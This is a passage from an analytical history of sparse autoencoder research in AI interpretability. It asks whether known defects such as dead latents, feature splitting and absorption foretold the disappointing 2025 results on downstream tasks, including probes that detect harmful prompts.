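| 4 October 2023 | Paper by Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer; up to 131,072 latents |
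| 2 February 2024 | Bloom's public dictionaries | All residual stream layers of GPT-2 small |
| 25 March 2024 | Neuronpedia's platform for sparse autoencoders | Public website |
| 21 May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet; up to 34 million latents |
| 6 June 2024 | Paper by Gao and colleagues | GPT-4; 16 million latents |
| July to August 2024 | Gemma Scope | Over 400 autoencoders; over 30 million latents |
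| August 2024 | Goodfire's seed round | $7 million |
| October 2024 | Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 26 March 2025 | Google DeepMind deprioritises the research | – |
| April 2025 | Goodfire's second round | $50 million |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Ten models with up to 27 billion parameters |
| 5 February 2026 | Goodfire's third round | $150 million |
| May 2026 | Qwen-Scope | Several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |

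Two of these milestones could reasonably mark the start of major investment. The earlier is 4 October 2023, when a leading AI company publicly committed to scaling up the method. Little money had gone into it by then, and the forum list had only 12 posts. A warning published before this date could have influenced the decision whether to scale up.

The later threshold is May to August 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first large training runs. The expense became visible then, and most other researchers joined afterwards. Of the 177 posts on the forum list, 127 date from 21 May 2024 or later. A warning published before this period came too late to affect Anthropic's initial decision, and perhaps too late to stop the large runs already under way. But it could still have reached most of the people who later spent months on the method, and the investors who had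 not yet put money into Goodfire.

The choice of threshold matters for anything published between 4 October 2023 and 21 May 2024. Till's argument about composed features and Gurnee's measurements of reconstruction errors both appeared in that period, so they count as early warnings only under the later threshold.

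## Were the warning signs visible before the major investment?

By the end of 4 October 2023, the day Anthropic publicly committed to scaling up sparse autoencoders, researchers had described all five defects but were treating only one as a limit of the method. By 21 May 2024, when Anthropic published the first dictionaries for a production model, researchers were treating three as limits.

| Defect | Described | Named | Measured | Treated as a limit | Months before 4 October 2023 | Months before 21 May 2024 |
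|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | 13 December 2022 | 13 December 2022 | 15 September 2023 | February 2024 | 10; −4 | 17; 3 |
| Higher model loss after splicing | 15 September 2023 | No settled name | 15 September 2023 | 15 September 2023 | 1; 1 | 8; 8 |
| Unexplained error | 15 September 2023 | July 2024 | 15 September 2023 | 6 June 2024 | 1; −8 | 8; −1 |
| Feature splitting | 4 October 2023 | 4 October 2023 | 4 October 2023 | February 2024 | 0; −4 | 8; 3 |
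| Feature absorption | 4 October 2023 | 22 September 2024 | 22 September 2024 | 22 September 2024 | 0; −12 | 8; −4 |

In the last two columns, the first figure is measured from the first description of the defect and the second from the date when researchers began to treat it as a limit. A minus sign means the date came after the threshold. The figures are rounded to whole months, so the 1 in the second and third rows stands for 19 days.

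Some of the dates are less certain than they appear. In October 2023, Anthropic described what was probably a case of absorption, but explained it as harmless. The date for dead latents is that of the first rough measurement in a language model, but Conjecture had already counted them on artificial data.

These dates don't show that a reader could have foreseen the disappointing results of 2025. That conclusion needs four premises:

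1. The defects were in print before the investment.
2. Readers could recognise them as limits of the method, and not as problems that better training would solve.
3. The defects implied that practical uses would fail.
4. The failures of 2025 came from these defects.

### What was in print, and where

The first premise holds for the May 2024 threshold, although nobody had yet shown that absorption was a general problem. It is weaker for October 2023, when only dead latents had been public for long. The rise in loss and the unexplained error had been public for 19 days, and splitting and the probable case of absorption appeared in Anthropic's own paper. Only Anthropic's researchers could take those last two into account before they announced their plans.

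The warnings were also easy to miss. Cunningham and colleagues reported the rise in perplexity in a paragraph on limitations and the dead latents in an appendix. Bricken and colleagues did report in their main text that, of the 4,096 latents in their main autoencoder, 168 never fired across 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They left both groups out of their later analyses, so their interpretability results cover only the remaining 89% of latents.

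### Engineering or science

In October 2023, Anthropic announced the results to a wider audience in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. It said that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science". The research paper similarly predicted that much of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on a difficult problem of engineering and scale, which leading AI companies were good at solving.

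The same closing discussion raised questions that more engineering might not answer. Bricken and colleagues wrote that without a satisfactory measure of success, they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". They didn't know how the best dictionary size or the amount of data needed would change with larger language models. Even if sparse autoencoders completely solved superposition, they expected to face at least one more fundamental barrier, turning millions of small findings into an understanding of the whole model. Elsewhere in the paper, they noted that latents matched their labels less well when firing weakly, which might mean the features were "not quite right".

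A careful reader could therefore have written a more sceptical announcement from the same paper, but evidence also supported the optimism. A human rater scored samples of latent and neuron activity for interpretability, without knowing which were which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each latent. The median correlation between matches was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. More training data had improved the latents, so it was reasonable to expect that still more would help.

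The second premise is hard to defend for October 2023, because Anthropic's paper presented dead latents as a matter of training settings and feature splitting mainly as a discovery about models.

The case that the warning signs were already visible is much stronger for May 2024. Sharkey had probably written his review of the Conjecture report by February. In it he listed several problems that sparse autoencoders left unsolved, including that they probably did not find the features that matter most to the network's computation and that they gave no automatic account of how features interact. Till published his argument about composed features in February, and Gurnee published his measurements of reconstruction errors in March.

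In a forum comment written between March and early May, Bloom made a point similar to Till's. He wrote that even if a model represented A as a single feature, the L1 penalty would probably lead the autoencoder to learn "A and B" and "A and B′" instead. This is close to an account of absorption, and Bloom later co-wrote the paper that named it.

Companies knew that basic questions were open. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. The team was investigating the method's weaknesses while investing in it, so the investment doesn't show that the team had overlooked them.

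### The downstream tests of 2025

A downstream task is one that people care about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

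The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources. Its jailbreaks and its ways of making harmless prompts look harmful had not appeared in training.

The researchers expected classifiers that use only a few latents to have an advantage over ordinary linear probes. If latents match the model's concepts, such a classifier should rely on the relevant ones. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it has more chances to learn accidental cues that fail on new prompts.

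They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and over 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. About 20 latents together fit the training prompts and worked on unseen prompts from the same sources, but they were clearly worse than the probe on the new sources and jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between single latents and the probe.

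A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had reported a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the original activations.

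They designed their comparison to measure what a practitioner would gain from access to sparse autoencoders. For each task, they first chose the standard method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added the autoencoder classifiers to the options and repeated the process. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly when these classifiers were included.

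The researchers had expected no gain under those easy conditions, because reconstructions lose information. They hoped for one in harder conditions, but found none with as few as two training examples or with classes of very unequal size. When some training labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, validation scores would have been misleading, so they compared an autoencoder classifier directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The autoencoder classifier did no better with wrong labels and often did worse when the test data differed.

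Several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders disappeared under closer examination. When classifiers using sparse autoencoder latents could draw on each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, instead of only its activation on the last token, the share of tasks on which they beat standard methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could also combine information across tokens. Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results repeatedly vanished when they found a stronger baseline.

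Both teams found latents useful for checking datasets. Google DeepMind researchers used a latent for question marks to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded without detecting harm. They removed this cue before the main experiment, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset by examining a latent. Logistic regression could find the same errors, though with less convenient tools.

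### Did the defects predict these failures?

The researchers' own expectations count against the third premise. Smith and colleagues knew about absorption, missing features and poor reconstructions, but still predicted that sparse classifiers would do relatively well on new jailbreaks. They found the opposite. If specialists who knew of all five defects did not foresee the failure, a reader of the 2023 papers could hardly have deduced it.

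The defects implied that a classifier built on latents would start at a disadvantage, because the latents are missing some information. It was still unclear whether the benefit of using a few meaningful latents would outweigh that loss. Even after the experiment, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe.

They suggested four possible causes and guessed that several were at work:

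- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in the model's own terms.
- The autoencoder may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly.
- Important directions may be missing from its dictionary.
- Latents may represent misleading cues just as well as relevant ones, so choosing a few latents gives no protection.

The second cause could include absorption and composed features, and the third is a form of unexplained error. The first and last causes would remain even if the autoencoder had none of the five defects.

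The clearest connection comes from linear probes that the team trained on reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes can use all the latents, so choosing too few cannot explain a lower score. With the original Gemma Scope autoencoders, the AUROC fell by 0.0018 on test prompts from the training sources but by 0.048 on prompts from new sources. On the new sources, the share of pairs of positive and negative prompts that the probe ranked wrongly rose from fewer than one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The reconstruction had lost or distorted information that mattered much more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

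Kantamneni and colleagues reported a case that resembles splitting. They trained classifiers to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them on French translations. One latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The dictionary apparently had a latent for the English phrase rather than for the concept, which the classifier would have needed to work in both languages. As with the latents for "the", whether this is a defect depends on whether the model itself has a feature shared between the languages, which the researchers did not test.

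Other results make it hard to blame a single defect. Autoencoders with more active latents gave better classifiers, which fits the finding that absorption is worse at low L0. But dictionary size made little difference, even though absorption increases with size in the Gemma Scope measurements. The researchers also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka design, which is meant to reduce absorption. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. If absorption had been the main cause, the Matryoshka design should have helped more.

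Marks, who had led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected to drawing conclusions about the method from these tests. He thought that even a perfect decomposition might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments tested whether basing a classifier on a few sensible concepts helps, which is a question about interpretability in general. But he accepted that people who had expected better should think less of sparse autoencoders because of their poor reconstructions and unclear latents.

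A commenter on the post by Kantamneni and Engels gave more specific reasons why even a perfect autoencoder could do worse than the standard methods. The study used one layer for every task, and the model might represent the relevant concept at a different layer. It might not represent some concepts as directions at any layer. A complex concept might also need more features than the classifier was allowed to use. In all three cases, the standard methods could still do well by combining many weak clues.

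Nanda, a senior author on both projects, replied to Marks that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, so if probes can detect it and autoencoders can't, that counts against autoencoders whatever the cause. He would have accepted a score slightly below the probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts.

Nanda also said that the classification results were only one reason he changed his mind. He listed others: sparse autoencoders had failed several downstream tests, had few convincing successes, and had a series of known problems, including composition, absorption and missing features. The defects therefore contributed directly to Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025, whether or not they caused the failed tests. The fourth premise is partly true, because unexplained error contributed to one of the failures, but nobody has shown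 how much the five defects contributed to the rest.

### Signs outside the five defects

#### Cost

The clearest early warning came in December 2022, when Conjecture called the method extremely costly and thought that applying it to the largest models might cost more than training them. Conjecture said the research might therefore never be useful for leading models, especially if people wanted to interpret them repeatedly during training. It suggested building models without superposition instead.

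The forecast relied on the estimate of more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, which Sharkey later regretted publishing. But Bricken and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2023 by a different calculation. A dictionary 100 times as wide as an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons has a million latents. Each latent needs 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the dictionary for a single layer has 20 billion weights. Bricken and colleagues thought that training it might cost more than training the original model had.

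This warning was visible before either threshold was reached, and companies invested anyway. Gemma Scope later showed that they could afford more than the warning suggested. The warning was about the cost of the explanations and gave no reason to expect them to be inaccurate or of little use.

Conjecture's results on language models did not match its results on artificial data, which was a better clue to a problem with accuracy. Conjecture's researchers listed the absence of consistent "true" features as one possible cause, but they soon suspected undertraining, a more ordinary explanation.

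Much later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported a less encouraging experiment on artificial data with known features. In the conference version, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Conjecture's success on artificial data therefore depended on the data. No such result was available before the investment.

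#### The transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues ran a control that could have raised more doubts than it did. They randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same weight values. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations and scored its latents automatically, using Claude to write and test explanations of them. The median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one.

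Much of the difference came from latents that fire on only one token. These were more common in the shuffled model, and a latent that fires only on the token "span" is easy to explain and predict. Among the other latents, those from the trained model scored higher. The human rater, who also considered the latents' effects on the model's output, preferred the trained model's latents overall. The control therefore showed that a high automated score can reflect patterns in the text that remain even in a model with no useful knowledge, but it did not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing real.

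The body of the paper mentioned the control and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone does. The higher median appeared only in an appendix.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended the test to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which first appeared in January 2025 as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". They compared trained models with several randomised versions. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by whether a language model could use an explanation of the latent to recognise the tokens on which it fired.

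The automated scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only in a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores did not capture a difference in the latents, which became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models but stayed simple in the random models.

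Heap and colleagues write that automated scores had distinguished well between trained and random models in Anthropic's paper, but that paper's appendix reports the reverse for the median. If researchers who ran the same kind of control could overlook this published result, few ordinary readers are likely to have noticed it in October 2023.

#### Nine of 180 board features

OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, allowed a more direct test. Earlier research had shown that simple linear probes can recover the state of the board from its activations, so researchers knew of features they might expect a good sparse autoencoder to find. On 5 March 2024, Robert Huben reported that his sparse autoencoder had latents that classified only 9 of 180 such features with an AUROC above 0.9. Each feature was a possible state of one square.

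Huben concluded that current techniques might miss most of a language model's interesting features, and later stressed the word "might". Readers questioned the quality of his OthelloGPT and whether it would naturally represent the state of a square as a feature. A run on an intermediate layer did better, finding up to 30 accurate latents, but that was still only a sixth of the total.

Sparse autoencoders might also be expected to do poorly on board games, because they are designed to find features that are rarely active, and many squares on an Othello board are occupied for much of the game. Heap and colleagues similarly argue that useful concepts in a board game need not be rare, whereas many concepts in language are. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), however, found that sparse autoencoders gave more robust and better separated insights into OthelloGPT's compositional features than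 linear probes did.

Huben's result was nevertheless the closest thing to a downstream failure before May 2024. It was public, easy to understand and featured prominently in the title of his write-up. He did not turn against the method. When Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, he wrote, under the name Robert Aizi, that it was great that the approach worked on a production-scale model.

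#### Casper's predictions

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, each with a probability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared 16 days later. In *EIS XIII*, Casper judged that it had done the first three things on his list, the only ones he had considered more likely than not, and none of the other seven. One of those seven, which he had thought unlikely, was a demonstration that the method could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as competing techniques could.

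Casper's list is good evidence that someone could doubt the method's practical value before the large training runs became public. But he predicted only what one paper would fail to demonstrate, not that later attempts would fail. His doubts were also about the lack of competitive tests, so they do little to support an argument based on the five defects.

### Hindsight

The warnings that mattered are easy to identify in hindsight, but the documents of 2022 and 2023 contain many caveats, and some of the most alarming turned out to matter least. Dead latents were the earliest of the five defects and, in early 2024, seemed to threaten the whole effort to scale up. By June, OpenAI had kept most latents alive even in a very large dictionary, so dead latents did not stop the method.

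This success, and the discovery that shrinkage was avoidable, gave researchers reason to expect that the other defects would be fixable too. In 2025, with two more years of evidence than readers had in 2023, Smith and colleagues wrote that it was still "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

People who saw the warnings early often remained optimistic. In the review that listed unsolved problems, Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to remain a fairly central method for the foreseeable future, though he cautioned that the future was hard to predict. Even in 2025, critics seldom rejected the method altogether. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders but wanted to keep them as one tool among others. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, still thought the results were poor for the effort spent. Kantamneni and Engels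 pointed out that many scientific advances take years to prove useful.

Whether a defect counted as a warning also depended on what people hoped to do with sparse autoencoders. Marks came to think that many had seen them as a step towards "enumerative safety", the idea of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking them. That requires a nearly complete and accurate list. Anyone hoping for this had reason to worry in October 2023, when large dictionaries kept splitting features, reconstructions lost part of what the model used, and nobody could tell whether a dictionary was correct. The same defects were much less worrying for Marks himself, who had always treated the method as a sophisticated form of clustering that might be useful despite its flaws.

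There was little evidence either way on whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. Researchers judged them by reconstruction error, loss and interpretability scores, which did not show whether they were better than simpler methods at a useful task. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders had failed to help with such a task. Both appeared in 2024, the first in September, after all three companies had published their large training runs.

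Researchers could have run a simple version of the test earlier. Linear probes were a standard technique long before 2023, and dictionaries for GPT-2 small were available to download from February 2024. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, a researcher recalled a 2023 project that had compared linear probes with several other ways of finding meaningful directions in a model. The group left out sparse autoencoders because people were only just discovering them.
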